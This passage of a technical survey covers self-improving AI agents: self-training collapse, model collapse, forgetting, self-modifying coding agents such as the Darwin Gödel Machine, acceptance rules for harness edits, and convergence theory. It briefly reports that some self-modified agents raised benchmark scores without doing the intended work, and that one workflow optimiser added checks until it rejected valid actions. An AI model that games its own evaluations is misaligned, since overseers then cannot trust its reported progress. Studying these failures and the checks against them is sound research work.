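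Wilson and colleagues measured these gradients in five models and found that errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as random noise. After correction for sampling noise, the voted updates pointed in the same direction as updates from the true answers. When they deliberately flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the average direction did not change, with a cosine of about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on solution length reduced the cosine to 0.29, and flipping about 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

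In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, so most did not follow the path from 45% to 15%. The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems that started with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

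These results don't contradict the later collapse, because the training runs were short and Wilson and colleagues reported them only up to step 20. Over nine of the early steps, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. Once a model starts to favour 0 everywhere, its wrong votes do share a direction, which is when the argument predicts failure. Training on the true answers also raised majority-vote accuracy on 500 mathematics problems further, from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on voted answers.

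The known remedies mostly limit how far the model can drift. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, true answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data, possibly because the model's answers to most of them already agreed, leaving little to gain. Taking all the votes from the original model also kept training stable, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed votes gave much less of the correct update than fresh ones, so they may also slow learning.

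The result also depends on the starting model. Among the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in mathematics gained from majority voting without collapsing. A Llama model that had failed could also benefit after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

### Losing rare cases over generations

A different kind of decline, called model collapse, can occur when each new model learns from text that the previous one generated. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known. Sampling alone can cause it, even without a faulty reward.

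Suppose one billing repair in a thousand involves a leap day. A sample of 1,000 generated repairs has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing no such case. If the next model learns about billing only from a sample with no such case, it won't learn about leap days and won't generate leap-day repairs for its successor to train on. Rare cases can disappear permanently this way, even though common ones remain.

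The damage depends on what happens to the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which is to add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose each model learns a single number, the average of its *n* training examples, and generates *n* new examples scattered around that average with variance *σ*². If these replace the old data, every generation adds an independent error, and after *t* generations the variance of the average is

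*t*·*σ*²/*n*

If the new examples join the old ones, the batch from generation *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the data, and its error counts for correspondingly less. The variance is then

(*σ*²/*n*)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

which never exceeds 1.65·*σ*²/*n*. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the original variance by 100 and accumulation by 1.63.

Accumulation bounds the error, but removing it requires new information from outside. In the simplest model that Zenil and colleagues consider, each generation mixes in a share *α* of the true distribution, which multiplies the initial error by 1 − *α* each time. With 10% real data per generation, about 12% of the error remains after 20 generations. A test suite also supplies outside information by rejecting bad repairs, but it can't bring back leap-day cases that the model no longer generates.

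### Forgetting earlier skills

Even accurate new data can damage a model, because the same weights serve many tasks. Training for one task may change weights that another depends on, and the sudden loss of the older ability is called catastrophic forgetting. SEAL, a method from 2025, illustrates the risk. As He and colleagues describe it, the model writes its own questions and answers about a text and receives a reward based on its performance afterwards. Suppose the coding agent learned the manual for the invoicing module this way, then the manual for payments. If the second reward covered only payments, training could overwrite what the agent knew about invoices without lowering the reward. Behaviour learned in safety training can be lost in the same way.

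Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, argue that this happens to every part of an agent's persistent state. For a small update to a state that already suits the old tasks, the increase in old-task error is approximately

(*η*²/2)·*g*ᵀ*Hg*

where *g* is the direction that favours the new task, *η* is the step size and *H* describes how sharply the old-task error rises in each direction. An update can be large and harmless if it avoids the directions that matter to the old tasks.

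Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution, penalises changes to whatever supported earlier success. For weights, the penalty is

½·Σ *kᵢ*·(*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*,old)²

where *θᵢ* is a weight and *kᵢ* estimates its importance to earlier tasks. The skill library merges related entries to make room and protects useful ones from deletion. The workflow optimiser receives a description of what made the original workflow succeed, and the memory store protects entries with a good record. These are scores on earlier tasks after the agent had adapted to new ones, in percent:

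| What the agent updates | Earlier task | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer service | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Workflow (GPT-5 nano) | Simple customer service | 46.8 | 55.7 |
| Skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Weights (Llama3.2-3B) | Anatomy | 68.9 | 70.3 |

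For memory, the remedy reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

Both agents in the table have adapted, so the comparison shows how much performance the remedy preserved, not how much the agents had forgotten. Yu and colleagues report that algebra scores fell as the skill library filled with entries on geometry and number theory, and that anatomy scores fell as the model trained on biochemistry and dentistry. The differences in the weights and skills rows are small, and some could be due to chance.

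The workflow differences are larger but may rest on few tasks, since scores on the simple airline tasks move in steps of about 7 points, which suggests there were only 14 tasks. The remedy also raised GPT-5.1's average on the new, complex tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%, so here the agent didn't have to lose old abilities to gain new ones. Without the remedy, the optimiser kept adding checks after failures, until the workflow rejected unusual but valid actions and ended episodes that could still have succeeded. A coding agent could develop the same problem by adding another validation step after every failed repair.

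Protecting a model's earlier abilities also makes outdated knowledge harder to unlearn. If the date in the company's contracts changes from 1 March to 28 February, a penalty on changing important weights will also make the agent slower to unlearn the old rule.

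## Rewriting the agent's own code and instructions

An agent can also change its harness instead of its weights. Suppose the coding agent often fails to run the invoicing tests after it edits a date. A note about this may have no effect, but the agent can edit its harness so that the tests always run before its final message. One reason *MOSS* (2026) gives for letting agents edit source code is that the effect is predictable and doesn't fade as the context grows. Developers can also read such an edit line by line and undo it. But a faulty edit can stop the agent from working at all, and then it can't repair itself.

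*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, a 2024 system that can inspect and replace its own code while running. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), from 2025, tests its versions on benchmarks and has the best one produce the next, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

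### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin version tests rewrites on a benchmark instead. It creates one new version of the agent in each of 80 generations, without changing the language model.

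A generation begins when the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Any version in the archive can be picked, with a chance roughly proportional to its benchmark score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. Of two versions with the same score, the system therefore picks one with two working children about twice as often as one with four.

The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add. A parent that often damaged files by replacing them whole might propose a more precise editing tool. The parent then receives its proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a child.

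Running the whole benchmark for every child would be too expensive, so the system tests in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

Finally, the system stores the child in the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. The child doesn't have to beat its parent. Its score only affects how often it becomes a parent and whether it is the best version at the end.

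### Why the archive keeps weaker versions

If the system kept only improvements, it would lose any change that lowers the score now but makes a better change possible later. In the SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors, from generations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that every child must beat its parent would have ended that line. One or both of these drops may have been noise, but noise is also a reason not to discard a version after one test.

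Zhang and colleagues found that the full system did better than two reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in later agents didn't help with further modifications. This version's scores rose early and then quickly levelled off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change made later progress harder. This second comparison doesn't show that an archive is better than keeping only the best agent, because the reduced version kept the latest agent even if it was worse than an earlier one.

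With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The useful changes included viewing files by line, replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a model from 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol started at 81.5% on the same benchmark in the memory experiments of 2026.

On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The second gain was smaller, probably because the system chose the best of many versions by their scores on a small sample, which favours versions that were lucky on those tasks.

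Much of the improvement carried over to other settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Good versions with poor descendants

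SICA builds on its best version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers. Both rely on good versions having good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the score used to choose parents with the best average score among each version's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would be perfect. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

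A version's own score was therefore a poor predictor of how well its descendants would perform. Measurement error may be part of the reason, since a score from a few dozen tasks is only a rough estimate of the version's own ability.

Wang and colleagues judge a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They add up the tests that every member of the clade has passed and failed:

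clade score = passes / (passes + failures)

Suppose version A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 8 and 7 of 20. Version B passes 10 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 14. A's clade score is 27/60, or 45%, and B's is 37/60, or 62%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on B, while a search based only on each version's own score would rank A higher.

The clade score's correlation with the best descendant was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the score would not include the result it was meant to predict. Versions with more tests count for more in these figures. When every version counted equally, the SWE-bench correlation fell to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, and the Polyglot correlation rose to 0.87. A new version has no descendants, so its clade score is at first its own score.

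The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides after each test whether to create another version or test an existing one. It adds a version whenever the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of versions, so it would have about 55 versions after 800 tests. It picks versions by Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each version from the range that fits its results so far and picks the version with the highest draw. Untested versions have a wide range, so they are sometimes picked, but a version that fails nine tasks in a row soon stops being tested.

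Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests. GPT-5 wrote the changes and GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks on SWE-bench, while two Qwen models did so on Polyglot. Scores are in percent:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
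| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The saving in computing time is clearer than the gain in score, since 3.3 points on 60 tasks is only two tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine also beat SICA by only two tasks, even though SICA got stuck after 360 tests because its prompts had outgrown the context window. This is weak evidence that keeping an archive works better than building on the best version.

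In a larger run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised GPT-5-mini's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading harness designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with exact knowledge of how good each clade would become could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The result assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources. It doesn't show how close an estimate from a few hundred tests comes to this ideal.

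### What newer systems check before keeping a change

A search can keep weak versions because nobody depends on them. An agent in daily use usually runs one version, so it needs an acceptance rule for deciding when a new version may replace it. The 2026 systems differ mainly in this rule.

MOSS collects failures from real use, has a separate coding agent edit the harness, and replays the same failures with the new version in temporary copies. The user must approve the change, and the system restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. On four tasks, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a new version can improve on the failures while getting worse at tasks that used to succeed. Replaying only failed leap-day renewals, for instance, wouldn't reveal that the repair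 had broken monthly payments.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, guard against this with two sets of tasks. The model sees its failures on the first set, already grouped by cause, and proposes several small edits to its own harness. It never sees the transcripts of the second set. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, Self-Harness accepts an edit when

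Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above zero

The accepted edits suited each model's particular weaknesses. MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning after 50 tool messages that it might be stuck in a loop. Qwen3.5 told itself not to repeat a failed command unchanged. These are the scores on the second set before and after the edits, in percent (Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks):

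| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Self-Harness also used the second set to choose which edits to keep. The rule also lets some useless edits through. An edit with no effect has at least an even chance of scoring no lower on each set, so it would pass roughly a quarter of the time or more. When several edits pass in the same round, Self-Harness merges them without first testing the combination against the old version, so edits that help separately could do harm together.

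The Self-Harness rule compares totals, so it can accept an edit that breaks one task if the edit repairs another in the same set. *HarnessX* (2026) uses a stricter rule that rejects any change that breaks a task the agent has already solved. Before this check, a model compares the claims made for the change with the transcripts, and ordinary code checks that the new version builds and runs. The model can recommend a change but can't overrule the checks.

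A rule this strict can also block good changes. If an agent solves each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, a harmless change has only a 36% chance of passing all 50 when each task is run once. Different tasks may also need conflicting behaviour. On the general assistant questions of GAIA, a single harness stopped improving. HarnessX then allowed several variants. It created a new one when a change helped some tasks and hurt others, and sent each task to the variant with the best record on similar tasks. With variants, the score rose by 13.6 points over 15 rounds without falling back.

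HarnessX gained 14.5 points on average across five benchmarks and three models. The largest gain was 44.0 points, for the small model Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld. These results come from tasks the system had also used to develop its changes, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

Other systems address particular gaps in these rules. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) tests a change on tasks related to the behaviour it targets, then confirms it on a second batch of mostly unused tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) requires the edited code to have run during the test, since an edit that never ran can't have caused a gain. *TransHarness* (2026) describes a system, AHE, that checks whether an edit had the effects its author predicted. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.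 These checks matter partly because some self-modified versions have raised their scores without doing the intended work.

Most of these rules measure success on tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists other ways a harness can get worse, including higher costs, weaker safety and worse performance on rare but important tasks.

### When performance swings between iterations

An agent can get every rare case wrong and still have a high overall score. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from Massachusetts General Hospital. The system, Pythia, used Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a clinical note recorded a given symptom. It began with a prompt containing only the symptom's name and revised it over seven iterations.

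In each iteration, Pythia classified 200 development notes and computed its sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) and specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it left unflagged). If it had missed too many cases, one agent explained the misses and another broadened the prompt. If it had flagged too many notes, the agents added exclusions instead. The researchers measured the results on a separate set of 200 notes.

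For brain fog after Covid, which appeared in 3% of notes, sensitivity on the separate set varied between 0% and 100%. An exclusion added to reduce false alarms also removed true cases, and the attempt to recover them brought the false alarms back. At iterations 3 and 6, the system found none of the true cases, but its accuracy was still between 95% and 97%. Only about six of the 200 notes recorded brain fog, so a system that flags nothing is right about the other 194, or 97%.

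The F1 score makes this failure visible because it leaves out correct negatives:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A system that finds no cases scores zero. The researchers tried two remedies and compared the F1 scores on the separate set:

| Symptom | Share of notes | Iteration 1 | Iteration 7 | With guiding agent | With selector agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
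| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The guiding agent told the system to try another direction whenever an iteration failed to improve. For brain fog, this produced the best F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but an F1 of zero on the separate set. The selector agent let all seven iterations finish and chose the one with the best development score. Only the selector worked, but it chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so it prevented the damage by discarding every later revision.

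Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) concludes that letting such a process run and then picking the best result works better than steering it. The evidence is mixed. For chest pain and shortness of breath, the guiding agent did better than the unguided seventh iteration. Selection also requires enough cases. The second iteration would have scored 0.44 on brain fog, but it wasn't selected because the development set had too few cases.

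Cagan and colleagues say that the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. This fits the swings in sensitivity but not the final losses, since shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45% of its F1 score, compared with 17% for chest pain. The swings occurred even though Pythia had a safeguard that returned it to the previous prompt to try again if a new prompt had a lower F1 on the development notes.

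### Does a better agent make better changes?

For a coding agent, changing its own harness is another programming task. If it gets better at programming, it might also get better at improving itself, and each gain would make the next one easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this assumption.

Its first comparison gives some support for this. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent made all the changes, but continued when improved agents made them. However, several of the early improvements were better tools for editing files, so the improved agents may have become better at carrying out changes to their code without becoming better at choosing them.

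The weak correlations in the Huxley-Gödel study are evidence against a close link between how well an agent solves tasks and how good its descendants are, and so are the Self-Harness results. On AppWorld, GLM-5 started slightly behind MiniMax M2.5, at 41.1% against 45.6%, but its own edits raised its score to 77.8%, while MiniMax reached 55.0%. GLM-5 may have proposed better changes, or it may have been better at using them. An experiment that gave successive versions of an agent the same code to improve, and tested every result with the same model, would help separate these explanations.

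The agent's programming ability is also only part of the process that improves it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, go further by making the modification procedure editable too. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator from those that can also change the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Self-Harness belongs to the first group. Its model and evaluator stay fixed, so any difference in score between rounds comes from changes to the harness or from chance.

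## When repeated updating converges: the mathematics

A self-updating agent repeatedly applies its update rule *U* to the result of the previous update. Mathematicians have known for a century when such a process settles. Their theorems apply only in part to language-model agents, because each assumes something about the update rule, the evaluator or the tasks.

### Fixed points and contractions

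Suppose the update rule squares a number. It has two fixed points, 0 and 1, because squaring leaves both unchanged. A sequence that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and on towards 0. One that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and grows without limit. A fixed point is stable if states that start close enough to it stay close, so 0 is stable and 1 is not. The coding agent's notes could also be at an unstable fixed point, staying unchanged for months until one odd bug report sets off a series of rewrites.

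A contraction is a rule that brings any two states closer together. For some number *ρ* below 1 and every pair of states *x* and *y*,

distance(*U*(*x*), *U*(*y*)) ≤ *ρ* · distance(*x*, *y*)

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on a complete space of states has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated updating converges to it from any starting state. Complete roughly means that the space has no gaps where a limit should be. Each update multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by *ρ* or less. There can't be two fixed points, because *U* would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

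The remaining distance to the fixed point is at most *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the length of the latest move. This multiplier is 4 at *ρ* = 0.8 and 99 at *ρ* = 0.99, so an agent whose notes barely change may still be far from its fixed point. An agent can also settle when its rule is not a contraction. For example, an agent whose rule never changes anything settles at once, but two different starting states remain as far apart as before.

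Applying the theorem to notes also requires a distance between texts, and similar wording can hide different instructions.

Real updates also involve chance, since the model samples its output and the tasks vary. Let *x* be some property of the agent, such as its caution, measured from its fixed point, and let

*x*(*t*+1) = *ρ*·*x*(*t*) + noise

where the noise is independent at each update, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each update multiplies the variance of *x* by *ρ*² and adds 1. If *ρ* is below 1, the variance settles at 1/(1 − *ρ*²).

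| *ρ* | What remains of an initial error after 100 updates | Spread due to noise after 100 updates (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | almost nothing | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 3.20 |
| 1 | all of it | 10 |
| 1.05 | about 130 times the original | 411 |

At *ρ* = 1, each update is unbiased, but nothing pulls the agent back. This is the simplest form of drift, and its spread grows with the square root of the number of updates.

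Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, apply a similar bound to self-revising language models and other feedback loops. The expected distance from the fixed point after *t* updates is at most *ρ*^*t* times the initial distance, plus *σ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *σ* limits the disturbance in each update. With *ρ* = 0.8 and *σ* = 1, the second term is 5. This is looser than 1.67 because it allows for every disturbance pushing in the same direction. Wu and colleagues caution that a single series of shrinking revisions doesn't establish a contraction. A direct test would be to revise several different drafts and measure whether they become more alike.

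### Updates that never make a policy worse

Repeatedly applying a contraction converges to a fixed point, but that point may be bad. Policy iteration, a classic method in reinforcement learning, also guarantees that no update makes the policy worse. It assumes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by *γ*^*t* for some discount factor *γ* below 1.

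The method alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Under the current policy, a state's value equals the expected immediate reward plus *γ* times the expected value of the next state. Using this equation to update a table of values is a contraction with *ρ* = *γ*, so repeated updates converge to the true values. The method then improves the policy by choosing, in each state, the action that would be best if the agent followed the old policy afterwards.

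Suppose the coding agent always patches a bug at once. The patch works half the time, and a successful patch earns a reward of 1, so the policy's value is 0.5. Running the tests first gives a reward of −0.1 but raises the chance of a successful patch to 90%. With *γ* = 0.9, testing first has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, so the improved policy runs the tests.

The new policy can't be worse, because making the new choice once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as the old policy in every state. Making the new choice twice is then at least as good as making it once, and so on. A finite problem has only finitely many policies, so the process ends, and the final policy is the best one.

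This argument holds only if the value of every state is exact. If the estimated value of each action can be wrong by up to *e*, an update meant to improve the policy can lower its value by as much as 2*e*/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, the loss can reach 1, which is more than the coding agent could earn from the whole task. An agent that judges a strategy from a handful of episodes will often have errors larger than 0.05.

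The state must also contain everything relevant, but a language-model agent sees only its prompt. Memory could supply what is missing, though learning to use it is difficult. *The act of remembering* (2020) analyses a recall task with four actions, where the agent can write to an external memory. A policy-improvement algorithm from 1995, starting from random choices and given perfect value estimates, converges to a suboptimal policy however many bits of memory the agent has. This is probably because the agent gains nothing from writing useful notes until it reads them, or from reading its notes until they are useful.

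### When two states share a parameter

When there are too many states to store their values in a table, an agent has to estimate the values from a smaller set of parameters. Improving one estimate then changes others, and the update may no longer be a contraction.

Suppose a single weight *w* determines two estimates, *w* for the first state and 2*w* for the second. The first state leads to the second with no reward, and all true values are zero. After each such transition, the agent moves the first estimate towards *γ* times the second:

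*w* ← *w* + *α*(*γ*·2*w* − *w*) = *w*·(1 + *α*(2*γ* − 1))

With a step size *α* of 0.1 and *γ* = 0.9, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08. After 100 updates, *w* is about 2,200 times as large, although the correct value is zero. This happens because the agent keeps raising the first estimate towards a target that rises faster. A smaller step size only delays the growth, which takes about 970 updates with *α* = 0.01.

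Whether *w* diverges depends on which transitions the agent learns from. If the agent also updates after leaving the second state, where the task ends with no reward, that update multiplies *w* by 0.6. Together, the two updates multiply *w* by 0.65, so repeating them shrinks it toward zero. Divergence therefore requires shared parameters, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and training data that over-represent some states. An agent that trains its model on selected transcripts can easily meet all three conditions. Training on majority votes failed in a related way when a shared preference for one answer spread to every problem.

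### Why smaller steps reduce noise

Suppose the agent keeps a score *Q* for each note and updates it after every episode in which it used the note:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

where *r* is the reward. This is the noisy example again, with *ρ* = 1 − *α*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use this rule to decide which past experiences a frozen language model should see. They prove that the expected error shrinks by a factor of 1 − *α* at each update, while the variance of the score settles at *α*/(2 − *α*) times the variance of the reward.

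If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with a note, and each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, the true average is 0.4. With *α* = 0.1, the note's score loses 99% of its initial error in 44 updates but then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.21. With *α* = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.065, but removing 99% of the initial error takes about 460 updates.

Stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro began in 1951, removes this trade-off by shrinking the steps over time. The steps must add up to infinity so that the score can correct an initial error of any size, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the total noise stays limited. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions and give the average of all rewards so far. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so half the initial error is never corrected.

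*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2021) uses these two conditions to prove that the values in an agent's memory converge. The agent plays games and navigates mazes, and its memory holds numbers rather than notes. The theorem assumes a finite environment and a fixed model of the rewards, although the full algorithm keeps training that model.

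Shrinking steps suit facts that don't change. After 1,000 observations, a new one has only about 0.1% of the weight in the average, so an agent would take a long time to notice that the company had changed its contracts. Simsek's Memory Worth score has this weakness because it is such an average. With a constant step, the agent keeps adapting, but its estimate always remains noisy.

The *MemRL* proof assumes a frozen model, a fixed set of tasks and an endless series of updates to each note's score. Many deployed agents use a frozen model for months, but their tasks change. The third assumption is also doubtful, because the agent updates a note's score only when it retrieves that note. A good note that fails twice by bad luck may then rank too low to be retrieved again, in which case its score would never recover.

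### Agents that change their own data

So far, the data have come from a source that the agent doesn't affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, an agent that trains on its own transcripts affects its training data, since its policy determines which transcripts exist.

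Let *θ* be the model and *D*(*θ*) the distribution of data that results from using it. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced under the last one:

*θ*(*t*+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*(*t*))

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers. The sensitivity *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness *β* limits how much a change in the data changes the slope of the loss. The curvature *c* measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum (the literature calls it *γ*). Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most *ε*, which moves the next best model by at most *εβ*/*c*. Retraining is therefore a contraction, and converges to a single stable model, if

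*εβ*/*c* < 1

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin. A feature *X* is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + *θX*. The true probability is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Retraining sets the new *θ* to *μ* + *εθ*. With *μ* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.25, *θ* goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and settles at 0.267. When *X* is +1, the model then gives heads a probability of 77%, which matches the true probability.

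The model with the lowest loss, however, has *θ* = 0.4. It predicts 90% when the true figure is 80%, but its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions make the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining never finds this model because it treats the latest data as fixed.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all possible models. Retraining reliably converges to that model if *εβ*/*c* lies between 1/2 and 1.

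When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 if *θ* is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and each new *θ* is the outcome just observed. Then *θ* alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A coding agent could alternate in a similar way when handling leap-day bugs in renewals. If its notes list renewals as risky, it checks them carefully and none fail. The next version learns that renewals are safe and skips the checks, so the failures return.

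Taking smaller steps doesn't always make repeated updating converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example with *εβ*/*c* above 1 in which a gradient step of any size moves the model further from the stable point.

Data from outside the loop help retraining converge. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share *s* of the data doesn't depend on the model, which reduces the contraction factor to (1 − *s*)·*εβ*/*c*. If the factor would otherwise be 1.25, retraining becomes a contraction once outside data make up more than 20% of the total. Changes in the outside data then move the stable point, so retraining may have to continue to keep up with it.

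Keeping old data can also help. In the alternating example, suppose each new model is the average of all outcomes so far instead of just the last one. Starting from 0, the models are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching 1/2 in ever smaller swings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a general version of this for any learning method whose average regret falls to zero, meaning that in hindsight no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the method encountered. A random mixture of the models it produced is then approximately stable, however the data respond to them. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can be computationally intractable when *εβ*/*c* exceeds 1.

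Current agents don't meet the original condition. The loss of a neural network isn't curved upwards everywhere, and an acceptance rule that switches a feature on or off can change the data abruptly. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining loses its guarantee if any one of the assumptions fails. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas a billing program keeps every earlier edit. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history, but their guarantee applies to the mixture of models, not necessarily to the latest one.

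### Two meanings of convergence

It is unclear what should stop changing when an agent converges. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions of convergence for agents with a finite number of internal states, one based on behaviour and the other on performance. A state includes everything inside the agent, such as its weights and memory.

The range of an agent's future behaviour can be measured by the number of internal states a simpler agent would need to reproduce everything the original might still do from time *t* onwards. This number can fall as the agent stops using some of its possible behaviours, but it cannot rise. The agent's behaviour has converged when the number stops falling. An agent that always gives the same answer can be reproduced with only one state.

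For performance, they compare the agent's expected future results on different visits to the same internal state. The largest difference from time *t* onwards is called the distortion, and it also can't rise as *t* increases. If it is zero, the agent's performance changes only when its internal state changes.

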